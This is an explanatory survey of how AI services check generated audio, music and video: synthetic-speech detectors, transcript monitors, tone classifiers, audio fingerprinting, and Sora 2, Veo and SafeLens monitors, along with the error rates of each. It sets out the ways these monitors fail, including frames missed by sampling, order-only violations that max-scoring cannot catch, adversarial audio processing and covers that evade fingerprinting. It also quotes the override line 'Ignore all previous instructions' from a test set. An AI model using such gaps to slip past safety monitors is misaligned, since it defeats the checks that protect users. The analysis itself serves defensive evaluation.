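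Detecting synthetic speech means deciding whether a person or a machine produced a recording, regardless of whose voice it resembles. A detector doesn't need a stored sample of anyone's voice. It learns the small irregularities that speech generators leave in the sound, usually from large collections of real and fake examples. A generative service can't use a detector to find forbidden clips in its own output, because every clip there is synthetic and most are permitted. Detectors are useful for checking uploads, consent statements and telephone calls. A service can use a watermark to recognise its own clones, but probably not those of a competitor that uses a different watermark or none.

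Error rates were well above 0.13% on harder tests. ASVspoof contests before the fifth used about 100 speakers recorded in studio conditions. ASVspoof 5 used almost 2,000 speakers who recorded themselves on their own equipment, and the people who built the fakes could tune them against sample detectors. Two detectors that had done well on the older data had equal error rates of 29% and 36% on the new data. The best entry restricted to the contest's own training data reached 8.61%. Teams that could also use large models pre-trained on other speech did much better, and the best of them reached 2.59%.

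That winning detector would have accepted every recording, including all the fakes, at the threshold the organisers had fixed beforehand. They recommended that teams report each score as a log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how much more probable the recording is if it is real than if it is fake. On that scale, the weights they had given the two kinds of error put the threshold at −log(1.90) = −0.64. Several top teams, including the winner, instead submitted scores between 0 and 1, which are all above that threshold.

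The winner's system ranked real and fake recordings extremely well, but the threshold was wrong for its scores, as with OpenAI's moderation service on pictures of self-harm. Rescaling the scores is fairly easy with labelled examples. Without that adjustment, one competitor with an equal error rate of 3.42% would have been far more useful in practice, because its scores were much closer to the right scale.

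In a later analysis covering 53 teams, also titled *ASVspoof 5*, Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026) find that performance drops under adversarial attacks, in which someone processes fake audio to fool the detector, and under compression by a neural codec, which uses a network to encode speech and rebuild it. The rebuilding may leave traces in real speech that resemble those of a speech generator, which would make real and fake recordings harder to tell apart.

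The contest data were also entirely in English. The organisers kept some details of the attacks private, which *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) says can make results hard to reproduce. The RADAR Challenge 2026, which Luong, Liu and colleagues organised, tests detectors on more than 100,000 clips in English, Mandarin, Japanese, Vietnamese and two regional varieties, with added noise, echo and compression. Detectors also have to keep up with new generators, but the ASVspoof 5 fakes date from 2024 or earlier.

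If one consent statement in 100 were synthetic, a detector operating at its equal error rate of 2.59% would be right in about 28% of its flags. A flag would therefore be a reasonable basis for asking a customer for further proof, such as a live video call, but a poor reason to ban them.

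## How are the words, sounds and music in generated audio checked?

Speaker verification can check that a model is using the right voice, but it can't detect harmful speech, such as instructions for a bomb. The usual way to check the words is to transcribe the speech and run a text monitor on the transcript. For GPT-4o, OpenAI ran its existing moderation classifier on transcripts of both the user's speech and the model's answers, and blocked the output if the classifier found certain severe violations.

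### Reusing a text monitor

If a service transcribes generated speech and checks the transcript with its text monitor, it doesn't have to build a second monitor. The written policy, training examples and later improvements to the text monitor apply to speech too. Transcription is also fairly cheap. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) lists a model that transcribes people as they talk at $0.017 a minute, or about a dollar an hour.

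OpenAI added a prompt filter for erotic and violent speech, which may be more evocative aloud than in writing. The filter checks the transcript of the user's request, so if GPT-4o produced erotic speech without being asked, only the general check on its answers could catch it.

Any mistake in the transcript passes to the text monitor. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (Ranjan, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical error rate on noisy speech at 8–12% of words, and gives the example of "transfer 1000" becoming "transfer 100". If each word had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, a five-word phrase would be transcribed correctly only about 59% of the time. Generated speech should be easier to transcribe than a phone call from a busy street, because the service can take the audio straight from the model.

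Developers can also train the text monitor to handle transcription errors. *AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) used a synthetic voice to read its training texts aloud, transcribed the recordings and trained the monitor on the imperfect transcripts. On one set of spoken test clips, the monitor's error rate in separating safe from unsafe content fell from 9.8% to 6.4%. Its F1 score was 0.86 in English, the only language in its training data, but between 0.56 and 0.69 in the 16 other languages tested.

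Even a perfect transcript contains only the words. "You are a genius" can be praise or an insult depending on the tone. A moan or a gunshot may not appear in the transcript. A sexual sentence is a far more serious violation in a child's voice than in an adult's.

### What OpenAI's comparison measured

OpenAI published a comparison of GPT-4o's safety in text and audio. It converted the prompts from its existing text tests to speech, had GPT-4o answer aloud, then transcribed the answers and graded the transcripts with its standard text classifier. The comparison measured the safety of GPT-4o's answers and did not test an audio monitor.

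| Measure | Text | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that were not unsafe | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| Harmless requests not refused | 0.89 | 0.91 |

In this test, GPT-4o's trained refusals worked about as well in speech as in writing. Here "not_unsafe" describes the generator's own answers, whereas in the Sora 2 card it is a monitor's recall. The classifier graded the answers, and the test didn't measure how often its grades were wrong. The test also didn't cover sound, so an answer with acceptable words and a menacing delivery would have passed.

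OpenAI acknowledges that synthetic prompts may not represent the intonation, background noise and interruptions of real calls. Its testers also saw anecdotal evidence that GPT-4o became less safe when the input had noise or echoes, or when someone interrupted an answer.

### Safeguards during a live call

OpenAI's newer voice system, GPT-Live, ends a call only in higher-risk cases. In other cases, it can steer the answer elsewhere or, according to OpenAI, show support resources as text, which would suit a caller in distress better than being cut off. False positives therefore do less harm, because an unnecessary change of subject is less disruptive than a lost call.

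GPT-Live can pass difficult questions to OpenAI's flagship models, whose safeguards then apply to that work. Additional monitors for biological and chemical risks may end the call, and OpenAI may give worse service to people who repeatedly abuse the system.

OpenAI says these safeguards are designed to be on par with those for text, but it doesn't publish a miss rate or a false positive rate for them. The card's tables give scores for the models' responses to difficult prompts, some from recordings that users had agreed to share and some written by OpenAI and converted to speech. GPT-Live-1 scored 0.82 on emotional reliance, compared with 0.88 for the older voice model, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The new models did as well or better on most other categories.

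That comparison probably overstates the new models' improvement. OpenAI built the tests around cases where the older models were falling short, so a new model that was equally safe on average but had different weaknesses would have looked safer.

OpenAI also runs classifiers on sessions in voice products that other companies build on its Realtime API, and it can halt a conversation that violates its rules. Developers can add their own checks. The announcement doesn't give error rates or specify whether the classifiers work on transcripts or on the sound.

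### Does working on the sound help?

A classifier can also take the audio itself as input. It then has to learn what the words mean as well as how people say them, and there is much less labelled speech than labelled text. *Enhancing Multilingual Voice Toxicity Detection with Speech-Text Alignment* (2024) addresses this by using a text model to guide the training of a speech classifier, which needs no transcript once trained.

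Luo, Lin and colleagues (2025) make the most useful comparison with transcripts in *ToxicTone*. They collected about 52,000 short clips of Mandarin speech from the web, and at least four people labelled each one as toxic or not. The researchers then trained the same small classifier on different embeddings, which encoder networks produced from either transcripts or recordings.

| Input to the classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 |
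|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 56.0% | 59.1% | 0.575 |
| Sound, SONAR encoder | 58.4% | 50.3% | 0.540 |
| Sound, XLS-R encoder | 59.4% | 62.5% | 0.609 |
| Transcript and emotion encoder | 56.4% | 70.1% | 0.625 |
| Transcript, XLS-R and emotion encoder | 64.9% | 63.5% | 0.642 |

Switching from the transcript to the sound helped with one encoder and hurt with the other. SONAR represents the meaning of sentences, so it may discard much of the tone. Using the transcript and the sound together gave the clearest gain. The full combination caught more of the toxic clips than the transcript alone, and the false positive rate, inferred from the published percentages, fell from about 21% to about 16%. It is still a poor monitor, because it misses over a third of toxic clips and flags about one acceptable clip in six.

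The combination did best on angry and sarcastic tones. When specific words made a clip toxic, all the inputs did about equally well.

The size of the gain is uncertain because of how Luo and colleagues chose their clips. They started with 770,000 clips and kept almost exclusively those whose transcripts a text classifier had rated as probably toxic. This removed most cases of polite words in a nasty tone, where sound should help most, so it understates the value of sound. But it also removed the easy harmless cases, leaving acceptable clips whose words looked bad. These are especially hard for a transcript monitor, which overstates the value of sound. The transcript classifier was also simple, and a current language model might get more information from the same text.

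### Toxic by tone alone

Ba, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Content*, built a dataset that includes the missing cases, clips that are toxic only because of how they sound. These account for 6,728 of its 32,561 English clips. To make many of them, the researchers had GPT-4o write emotionally charged but harmless sentences, then had a speech generator read them in voices chosen to sound, for instance, sarcastic or sexual.

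The ToxiAlert classifier has one output for the kind of toxicity and another for whether it comes from the words, the delivery or both. On clips that were toxic by tone alone, it identified 91.6% of the sarcastic ones and 98.1% of the sexual ones. General models that accept audio did far worse at recognising tone as the source of toxicity. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an F1 score of 0.196 and GPT-4o Audio 0.003, compared with 0.833 for ToxiAlert.

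Much of ToxiAlert's lead probably comes from training on the same dataset. When the researchers also trained DeToxy, an older classifier, on that dataset, it separated toxic from safe clips with 85.7% accuracy, compared with 86.3% for ToxiAlert. ToxiAlert may also have learned to recognise the speech generator that produced many of the tone-only clips.

ToxiAlert did much worse on an outside dataset. It caught 80.9% of the toxic clips, but its balanced accuracy, the average of that figure and the share of acceptable clips it passed, was only 72.3%. This implies a false positive rate of about 36%. GPT-4o Audio caught 48.5% of the toxic clips, with a false positive rate of about 10%. Some of ToxiAlert's apparent false alarms may be correct, because the dataset's labels are based only on the words, but a monitor that flags a third of ordinary speech would be unusable in a voice service.

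General models may get weak results because they make little use of tone, even when their input includes it. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compared speech models with pipelines that transcribe first and then give the text to a matching language model. One of the speech models, Ultravox, behaved almost exactly like its pipeline, and in background noise the pipelines did better. The speech models' internal activations still contained information about tone, but the models made little use of it. *VoxSafeBench* (2026) found much the same with safety questions. Models could usually detect cues such as a child's voice or slurred speech but answered as if the cues weren't there. Both studies tested models that answer users and did not test monitors, but a company that builds a monitor on such a model will probably need to train it specifically to use tone.

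### Read-aloud tests and real speech

Many audio safety tests consist of written prompts read aloud by a synthetic voice, so high scores on them are little evidence that a monitor can judge tone. *OmniGuard* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested a reasoning monitor for text, images, video and audio. The larger version of the monitor had an F1 score of 0.878 on read-aloud prompts but only 0.437 on the English part of MuTox, a collection of recorded human speech.

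Toxic clips are rarer in MuTox, which by itself lowers F1, but accuracy also fell, from 89.2% to 75.4%. According to Luo and colleagues, about 18% of MuTox's English and Spanish clips are toxic. If the English share is similar, a program that flagged nothing would have been about 82% accurate.

A newer monitor did little better on MuTox. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 score of 0.454 for its larger model. That model scored nearly perfectly on two collections of spoken attacks, but a general model without the same safety training scored 0.998 on both, so those tests are too easy to separate a good monitor from a mediocre one.

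Ranjan and colleagues' VoiceSHIELD has a similar problem. It classifies sound directly and caught 293 of 300 malicious commands, with one false alarm in 647 harmless clips. But actors had recorded scripted lines such as "What's the weather like today?" and "Ignore all previous instructions", which a transcript monitor could easily tell apart. The researchers didn't test a transcript monitor. VoiceSHIELD also averages its features over the whole recording, so it could miss a brief violation in a long clip, as Google's averaging probe missed attacks in long prompts.

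Read-aloud tests resemble a voice assistant's output in one respect, since both contain clean synthetic speech. The tests become less representative as voice models learn to whisper, laugh and act.

The best evidence that direct classification works at scale comes from human voice chat. Roblox (2026), the online gaming platform, checks its players' speech with a classifier that handles up to 10,000 requests a second. The model is small by current standards, with 320 million parameters, and Roblox trained the open version on 300,000 hours of audio. The model scores each type of violation separately and works best on segments of up to 15 seconds.

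Roblox's *Launching More Languages for Our Open-Source Voice Safety Model* (2025) reports a recall of 59.1% for an earlier version of the classifier, up from 30.9%. Roblox says the 2026 version has 14% greater recall than its predecessor. If both figures come from comparable tests, recall is now about 67% or 73%, depending on whether Roblox means per cent or percentage points, and the classifier still misses more than a quarter of violations. That may be tolerable for insults between players, because repeat offenders give the classifier many chances to catch them, but it is less tolerable when a voice assistant starts explaining how to make a nerve agent.

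### Combining the transcript with the sound

*AudioGuard* describes a monitor that keeps the two kinds of evidence separate until the last step. One classifier works on the sound and scores cues such as a child's voice, a celebrity's voice or gunfire. Meanwhile, a text monitor scores the transcript for subjects such as fraud or sexual content. Written rules then combine the scores, for example:

block if s_child ≥ 0.5 and c_sexual ≥ 0.5

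Here s_child is the sound classifier's score for a child's voice and c_sexual is the text monitor's score for sexual content. The rule would block a clip with an s_child of 0.8 and a c_sexual of 0.6, but the same words in a voice with an s_child of 0.1 would not trigger it. An operator can change the rules without retraining either classifier.

A rule that requires two cues raises fewer false alarms but misses more violations. If each classifier detected its cue in 90% of clips that had it and 5% of clips that didn't, with independent errors, the rule would catch 81% of violations and flag 0.25% of clips that had neither cue.

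Kang and colleagues tested AudioGuard and Google's Gemini 3 on clips that often paired a restricted voice with harmful words. They counted an answer as correct only if it got both the voice and the words right. AudioGuard scored 83.2% and Gemini 3 scored 35.7%. On the words alone, they scored 93.6% and 93.4%, so nearly all of the gap came from recognising the speaker.

That part of the test put general models at a disadvantage. They had to name the celebrity, and the researchers accepted only an exact match. AudioGuard's sound classifier had been trained on a list of more than 6,000 public figures. Some general models also deliberately avoid naming people by voice, as OpenAI trained GPT-4o to do, and the test would count such a refusal as an error.

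The study can't show how much the sound classifier adds to a transcript monitor. It gives no result for a transcript monitor alone on the combined task, and the researchers had already discarded unsafe clips that ordinary transcript moderation could catch.

A transcript doesn't help with checking sounds without speech, such as screams, crashes and gunfire. AudioGuard classified 87.6% of clips of such sounds correctly. The paper gives Gemini 3's score as 74.9% in one table and 57.3% in another, although both seem to measure the same thing, so the size of AudioGuard's lead is unclear. Background noise lowered AudioGuard's score on the speech clips from 83.2% to 79.3%.

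### Music

Music also raises the problem of copyright. For GPT-4o, OpenAI built filters that blocked any output containing music, and in the early test version of its voice mode it also instructed the model not to sing. A ban like this is fairly simple to enforce because the filter only has to detect music, not identify whose it is. However, it also blocks music that isn't under copyright, such as traditional lullabies.

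Suno and Udio generate whole songs on request, so they cannot ban music altogether. Services like these can instead use audio fingerprinting to compare a song with a catalogue of existing recordings. In a common version, software measures how strong each frequency is at each moment and keeps only the strongest peaks. It then links neighbouring peaks into pairs and stores each pair as a short code, such as "440 Hz, then 660 Hz half a second later", along with its position in the recording.

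To check a new song, the software computes the same kind of codes and looks them up. A few will match by chance. In a real copy, many match with the same time offset. For example, codes at 5 and 9 seconds in the new song match codes at 65 and 69 seconds in the old one. Compression and background noise destroy some of the peaks, but enough usually survive to identify the recording.

An imitation can sound very similar to the original but share almost none of these codes. If someone performs the same tune one semitone higher and 5% faster, the pair above becomes 466 Hz and 699 Hz, 0.48 seconds apart. Even at the original pitch and speed, another singer starts notes at slightly different moments and produces different overtones. Music generators create new audio instead of pasting in old recordings, so even a largely memorised song may come out more like a cover version than a copy. Fingerprinting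 is therefore probably more useful for checking recordings that users upload than for checking generated music, as hash matching is for images.

Software can look for covers by comparing melodies or chord sequences, which stay recognisable when the key or singer changes. But many unrelated songs share the same four chords, and a larger catalogue produces more false matches. With 100 million recordings, keeping false matches to one new song in 1,000 would require an error rate of about one in 100 billion per comparison. Fingerprinting can reach very low error rates by requiring many codes to align, but a method that recognises covers has to allow for differences between versions, so it can't be nearly as strict.

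A song that only borrows a band's style may not share a melody with any of the band's recordings, so both methods may miss it. The service could refuse prompts that name the band, or use speaker verification if the song imitates the singer's voice. Copied lyrics are easier to find because the service can transcribe the singing and search for the text, although transcripts of singing over loud instruments will contain more errors than transcripts of ordinary speech.

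## How is generated video checked?

A generated video can break the rules in its pictures, its speech, its music or the way they combine. Companies mostly split the video into parts and check them with monitors built for images and text. Sora, OpenAI's video generator, is the best-documented example. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) describes the first version, which made clips of up to 20 seconds. Sora 2 added synchronised sound in September 2025.

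### The checks around Sora 2

Text and image classifiers screened each request to Sora 2, and the service made no video if they flagged the request. After generating a video, OpenAI checked frames from it, a transcript of its speech and written descriptions of its scenes. CSAM classifiers and a reasoning monitor much like the one for ChatGPT's pictures could then block the video. Thresholds were stricter for users who might be under 18 and for videos in the app's public feed.

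The soundtrack was checked less thoroughly. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) describes scanning transcripts of the generated speech, which would miss a menacing tone or a scream. It also describes blocking prompts for music that imitates living artists or existing works. A song generated without such a prompt might still have been too similar to an existing one and got through, but the artist could then ask OpenAI to take it down.

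To test the system, OpenAI collected thousands of adversarial prompts and ran them through a "helpful-only" version of the generator, which complies with harmful requests. It graded the resulting videos and measured how many the safeguards blocked.

| Category | Recall | Acceptable content passed |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 99.70% | 94.60% |
| Sexual content showing a real person | 98.40% | 97.60% |
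| Extremism and hate | 96.82% | 99.11% |
| Other sexual content | 96.04% | 96.20% |
| Political persuasion that breaks the rules | 95.52% | 98.67% |
| Violent or gory content | 95.10% | 97.00% |

Self-harm has both the highest recall and the most false positives (5.4%), as one would expect from a low threshold. By contrast, OpenAI's moderation service for developers rarely raised a false alarm about self-harm in the CERTH test but missed most of the self-harm pictures. For sexual content, the video monitor did better on both measures when a real person's likeness was involved, which a lower threshold can't explain. The reason may be the extra classifiers OpenAI applied to videos of real people, or those videos may have been easier to judge.

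Small differences between the rows may be due to chance. OpenAI doesn't give the number of videos in each category, but if a category had 500 violating videos, a recall of 95% would have a margin of error of about two percentage points. The false positive rates are probably higher than they would be on ordinary traffic, since even the acceptable videos came from prompts meant to cause trouble. Recall may be higher than it would be in the live service, where prompt filters would remove some of the blatant violations first, as they do for Images 2.0.

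It is also not certain that OpenAI's Sora 2 figures measure the output monitor alone. OpenAI labels both columns "at output", a phrase that in its 2024 card meant the result after both the prompt filters and the output monitor had acted. In the 2024 test on nudity and suggestive content, the prompt filters alone stopped 97.25% of violating samples and the whole system stopped 97.59%. Those percentages would fit a test of 291 samples in which the prompt filters missed eight and the output monitor caught one of the eight. The Sora 2 card's description of its test mentions only frames, captions and transcripts, so its figures probably do measure the output monitor alone.

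The service these figures describe is no longer available. According to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, the company closed the app and website on 26 April 2026 and set 24 September as the end date for the version that other companies could build on. Sora may return in another form. According to 杨 (2026), *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora*, a Chinese summary of The Information's October report *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora*, OpenAI was in talks to hand Sora to a startup that would sell it as a tool for film-makers. The two sides had not agreed terms, and it was unclear whether the startup would get the model itself. The monitors are separate from the generator, so a transfer of Sora wouldn't necessarily include them.

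### Children and other real people

For the first Sora, OpenAI built a classifier that estimated whether a picture showed someone under 18 or whether the accompanying text referred to a minor. This prompt filter also affected the output monitor. The service refused to animate realistic pictures of children that users uploaded. If a written prompt seemed to involve a child, the service could still make the video but applied much stricter thresholds for sexual content, violence and self-harm.

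OpenAI tested the classifier on nearly 5,000 pictures. The company's policy allowed drawings and cartoons of children as long as they weren't sexual, so the classifier was supposed to flag only the pictures in the first row.

| Type of picture | Number | Flagged as a child |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic children | 1,589 | 1,555 (97.9%) |
| Realistic adults | 1,370 | 36 (2.6%) |
| Fictitious adults | 965 | 7 (0.7%) |
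| Fictitious children | 1,050 | 323 (30.8%) |

(OpenAI's own accuracy figures for the two groups of adults appear to be swapped. The percentages here come from its counts.)

Precision was 81%, but 323 of the 366 false positives were drawings of children. On realistic pictures alone, precision would have been 97.7%. The classifier would often have wrongly flagged the work of a children's book illustrator, but seldom that of someone animating photographs of adults.

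The 34 missed children are more worrying, because a miss at this stage also leaves the output monitor at its looser setting. OpenAI acknowledges research finding that age-prediction models can underestimate the age of people from some racial groups, but it doesn't break its results down by race. Adults in those groups may have had far more than the average 2.6% of their pictures refused.

OpenAI loosened its rules on depicting real adults over time. Sora 2 launched with a ban on videos of real people who hadn't opted in, but by March 2026 users could upload photographs of family and friends after attesting that they had consent. This attestation is about as much evidence of consent as the ticked boxes that Consumer Reports criticised at voice-cloning companies. To compensate, OpenAI set stricter limits on what users could make from these photographs, and even stricter limits if anyone in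 them looked young.

People who had opted in with their own face and voice could also see and delete any video that included them, even other users' unpublished drafts. A person can recognise an embarrassing or hurtful video of themselves much more reliably than a monitor can, but someone else has already seen it by then.

Some violations depend on how people use a video later. OpenAI gives the example of a protest scene, which is fine in a film but becomes disinformation if someone posts it as news. No monitor can detect such misuse from the clip alone, so OpenAI also relied on user reports, account reviews and markings that identify a video as AI-made.

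### Google's Veo

Google also checks both requests and results for Veo, its video generator. Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines* describe filters that check prompts, including uploaded images and videos, for categories such as violence and sexual content. If a filter blocks a request, the developer gets an error message. If the developer gets fewer videos than they asked for, Google has blocked the others after generating them. Developers can therefore count how many of their generated videos Google blocks, but they can't view those videos to judge whether blocking them was right.

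Google DeepMind's *Veo 3 Tech Report* gives a hypothetical example of a user who asks for "a video of a civil conflict" and gets extreme gore. A prompt filter could prevent this only by refusing a request that a history teacher might reasonably make.

Google's published results are hard to compare with OpenAI's. Google DeepMind's *Veo 2 Model Card* reports "low violation rates" with filters on both inputs and outputs. These rates depend on the generator as well as the filters, so they could be low even if the output monitor caught very little. The *Veo 3 Model Card* reports that testers found policy violations and that the company dealt with specific problems before launch. Veo is still available, and Google DeepMind's *Veo 3.1* page presents that model as the company's leading video generator. The *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) describes a newer Google model that makes and edits video.

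### Violations between the sampled frames

Checking every frame takes a lot of computation, so monitors usually check a sample of them. For the first Sora, OpenAI scanned two frames per second for child safety and one per second for deceptive election content. It hasn't published a rate for Sora 2.

A monitor might check a ten-second clip, which runs at 24 frames a second, only at 0, 1, 2 seconds and so on up to 9. If the clip is unsafe only from 3.2 to 3.7 seconds, 12 of its 240 frames break the rules, and the monitor checks none of them. It would miss the violation however high its recall on single images.

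If the passage is equally likely to start at any moment, the chance that at least one sampled frame falls inside it is

P = min(1, d × r)

where d is the length of the passage in seconds and r is the number of frames checked per second. For half a second at one frame per second, P is 0.5. A monitor that recognises 95% of unsafe frames would then catch only 47.5% of such clips. To be sure of sampling a passage of length d, the monitor has to check at least 1/d frames per second, which is two per second here.

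Checking more frames also produces more false alarms if one flagged frame is enough to block the clip. The last column of the table is again based on the assumptions that the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless frames and that its errors are independent.

| Frames checked per second | Frames checked in ten seconds | Chance of sampling a half-second passage | Harmless clips blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
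| 0.5 | 5 | 25% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 10 | 50% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 20 | 100% | 2.0% |
| 24 | 240 | 100% | 21% |

On these assumptions, two frames per second looks like a good compromise for half-second violations, though the monitor would see only one frame of each, and that frame might be blurred. It would still miss 80% of violations lasting a tenth of a second. A service could also choose frames where the picture changes sharply, which would help with a sudden cut to something violent but less with a gradual movement.

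### Harm that lies only in the order

Even a monitor that checks every frame perfectly can miss violations that depend on the order of the frames. For example, a video of someone putting a ballot into a box, played backwards, shows someone taking a ballot out. A rule against fake evidence of election fraud might forbid the reversed video but not the original, even though both contain the same frames.

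To prove that a monitor can't separate them by taking the highest score over all frames, write the clip as V = (f₁, f₂, …, f_T), where f_t is the frame at position t and T is the number of frames. Let s(f) be the monitor's score for a single frame. The score for the clip is

S(V) = max{s(f₁), s(f₂), …, s(f_T)}

Now shuffle the frames. Let π be any reordering of the positions 1 to T, so that the shuffled clip is V_π = (f_π(1), f_π(2), …, f_π(T)). Its score is

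S(V_π) = max{s(f_π(1)), s(f_π(2)), …, s(f_π(T))}

Each frame appears exactly once in both clips, so both have the same scores in a different order. The largest score is therefore the same, S(V_π) = S(V), and the monitor blocks both clips or passes both, whatever the threshold. Playing a clip backwards reorders its frames, so the monitor must either miss the fake fraud or block the ordinary vote.

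The same argument applies if the monitor averages the frame scores, since an average doesn't depend on order either. It doesn't strictly apply to a monitor that checks only certain positions, because shuffling can move different frames into those positions. The two verdicts could then differ, but only because the monitor happened to check different frames. Cao, Guo and colleagues give this proof in *The Temporal Moderation Gap* (2026) and find that generators do produce clips that are harmful as a sequence even though a checker passes every frame.

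Text monitors have a similar problem when they judge an answer without its question. In both cases, the remedy is to give the monitor the missing information. For video, this means the frames in order or a description of what happens over time. Sora 2's written scene descriptions might have served this purpose if the model that produced them processed the frames in sequence, but OpenAI doesn't explain how it made them.

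### SafeWatch and SafeLens

Multimodal language models can receive a series of frames in order. SafeWatch-8B, a 2025 video monitor with 8 billion parameters, is one such model. According to *SAFELENS* (Nahin, Askari and colleagues, 2026), it encodes the written policies in parallel and discards visual information that seems irrelevant to them. Its developers also built a dataset, called SafeWatch, of two million videos labelled by several AI models.

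SafeLens, the monitor that Nahin and colleagues built in May 2026, is a cascade. It sorts videos into six harmful categories and a safe one, in these steps:

1. It takes between 2 and 20 frames from the video, at no more than one per second.
2. A small multimodal model with 2 billion parameters processes the frames together with the written policy, without producing any words.
3. A probe converts the model's activations for the last 100 tokens into a probability for each of the seven categories.
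4. If the highest probability is at least 0.9, SafeLens accepts that category and stops.
5. Otherwise, another small model writes a caption for each frame. The multimodal model then receives the frames again, along with the policy, the captions and the probe's probabilities, and reasons in words before it chooses a category.

The design of SafeLens's probe comes from Google's work on Gemini, but the probe works on the activations of a separate model used only for monitoring, so it can check videos from any generator.

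On 644 real videos used for tuning, the probe settled 67.4% of cases at the 0.9 confidence threshold, with 94.9% accuracy. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would let it settle 96.9% of cases with 85.7% accuracy. Those figures imply that it was right only about 65% of the time when its confidence was between 0.5 and 0.9, so passing those videos on for full reasoning is sensible. Using full reasoning only on videos the probe doesn't settle also saves much of the time it would take to use it on every video.

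The reasoning step depends heavily on the probe. With only the frames and the policy, the reasoning step averaged 69.7% accuracy on the final test, below the probe's 73.1% on its own. Adding captions raised its accuracy to 71.3%, adding the probe's probabilities instead raised it to 75.4%, and adding both raised it to 76.7%. In one published example, the model first called a misleading video safe, then changed its answer after receiving the probe's probabilities, which it cited as a reason. This is closer to deferring to the probe than to working out what the video shows. Captions seem to help by describing the video's content. In another example, they identified the setting as a dance studio, and the model stopped treating a dancer as sexual content.

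### Cleaning the training data

Nahin and colleagues found mistakes in SafeWatch's automatic labels, including a video with unverified medical claims that was marked safe. To remove bad examples, they estimated whether training on each video would help or harm the model's performance on the 644 tuning videos:

I(i, j) = ∇ℓ_i · ∇ℓ_j

Here ℓ_i is the model's error on training video i and ℓ_j its error on tuning video j. The gradient ∇ℓ lists how fast the error changes as each of the model's weights changes, and the dot product multiplies the matching entries of the two gradients and adds them up. If the sum is positive, a small adjustment that reduces the error on the training video also reduces it on the tuning video. The researchers kept a video if its average influence was positive within its own category and not negative overall.

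The filtered dataset contains 48,337 videos, or 2.4% of SafeWatch. Most of the reduction is because only 6.05% of SafeWatch is public. The filter removed about 60% of the public videos. Filtering still improved accuracy, which was 76.7% with the filtered videos, compared with 73.9% with all the public ones and about 73% with a random selection of the same size. Two students who labelled 100 of the remaining videos agreed with the existing labels nearly as often as with each other. However, the filter may have discarded some correctly labelled but unusual videos.

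### What the accuracy figures leave out

The final test used 535 AI-generated videos averaging about six seconds. The table shows the share of each category that the monitors classified correctly.

| Category (number of videos) | GPT-5.4 | SafeWatch-8B | SafeLens, probe only | SafeLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content (78) | 94.0% | 88.0% | 93.6% | 92.3% |
| Abuse (46) | 28.3% | 30.4% | 52.2% | 62.3% |
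| Violence (67) | 84.1% | 71.1% | 64.2% | 65.7% |
| Misinformation (75) | 16.4% | 50.2% | 52.0% | 76.4% |
| Illegal activities (26) | 52.6% | 23.1% | 73.1% | 70.5% |
| Extremism and hate (98) | 47.6% | 62.9% | 88.8% | 89.8% |
| Safe (145) | 90.8% | 90.8% | 87.6% | 79.5% |
| Average of the seven | 59.1% | 59.5% | 73.1% | 76.7% |

SafeLens has a large lead in average accuracy, but this doesn't show that it has higher recall, because a harmful video placed in the wrong harmful category counts as an error. For example, a monitor gets no credit for labeling a video of a gang beating someone as abuse if the dataset has it under violence, although a real service would have blocked the video either way. When the categories are weighted by size, SafeLens put 79% of the harmful videos in the right category, SafeWatch-8B 60% and GPT-5.4 55%. These figures are the lowest that each monitor's recall could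 be. The published results don't show whether GPT-5.4's true recall is, say, 60% or 95%.

The row for safe videos doesn't have this problem, because any harmful label on a safe video is a false positive. SafeLens's false positive rate was 20.5%, more than twice GPT-5.4's 9.2%. This difference is hard to see in the average because safe videos count for only a seventh of it, though they make up nearly all of a service's real traffic. Both rates would be far too high for a monitor that blocks videos by itself.

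The reasoning step accounts for much of the difference. The full system identified much more misinformation and abuse than the probe alone, but its false positive rate was 20.5%, compared with 12.4% for the probe. An operator who mainly wanted to avoid false alarms might do better to switch the reasoning off.

Familiarity with the dataset probably also explains part of SafeLens's lead. It was trained on videos labelled under SafeWatch's scheme, while GPT-5.4 had only the written policy. When Nahin and colleagues trained the plain 2-billion-parameter model on SafeWatch data, its accuracy on misinformation rose from 3.1% to 85.3%. The model probably learned what this dataset tends to label as misinformation, since one so small is unlikely to have become that much better at recognising falsehoods. After the same training, it passed 45.0% of safe videos, down from 95.6%.

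SafeLens did better on real footage. On 1,004 real videos kept out of training and tuning, it passed 90.5% of the safe ones, almost the same as GPT-5.4's 90.8%, and its average accuracy was 83.7%, compared with GPT-5.4's 54.5%. The extra false alarms may be specific to generated video, which would fit the evidence that some image classifiers do worse on generated pictures than on photographs. But the two test sets also differ in subject and length, which could also explain the difference.

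SafeLens can also miss brief violations because it samples frames. At one frame per second, it has about a 50% chance of sampling a half-second violation in a short clip. In a one-minute video, its 20-frame limit reduces sampling to one frame every three seconds, and the chance falls to about 17%. It also doesn't use the soundtrack, so it could not distinguish someone calmly explaining how to make explosives from someone explaining how to bake bread if the footage looked the same.

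## What can watermarks and provenance records add?

Once a user has downloaded a picture, the service's output monitor can no longer block it. Provenance, the evidence of where a file came from, is still useful if the picture turns up later in a news story or group chat, though it doesn't establish whether the picture is harmful.

Provenance can also help a company improve its monitors. If a forbidden picture circulates online with OpenAI's mark in it, OpenAI knows its safeguards missed it. Misses are otherwise hard to find, because nobody flagged them at the time.

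### Signed records attached to a file

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains the main technical standard for recording a file's history, in records also known as Content Credentials. When a generator finishes a picture, its software computes a cryptographic hash, a short code that depends on every pixel. It writes a record containing the hash, the tool's name and usually the time, then signs the record with the company's secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, recompute the hash and compare it with the one in the record.

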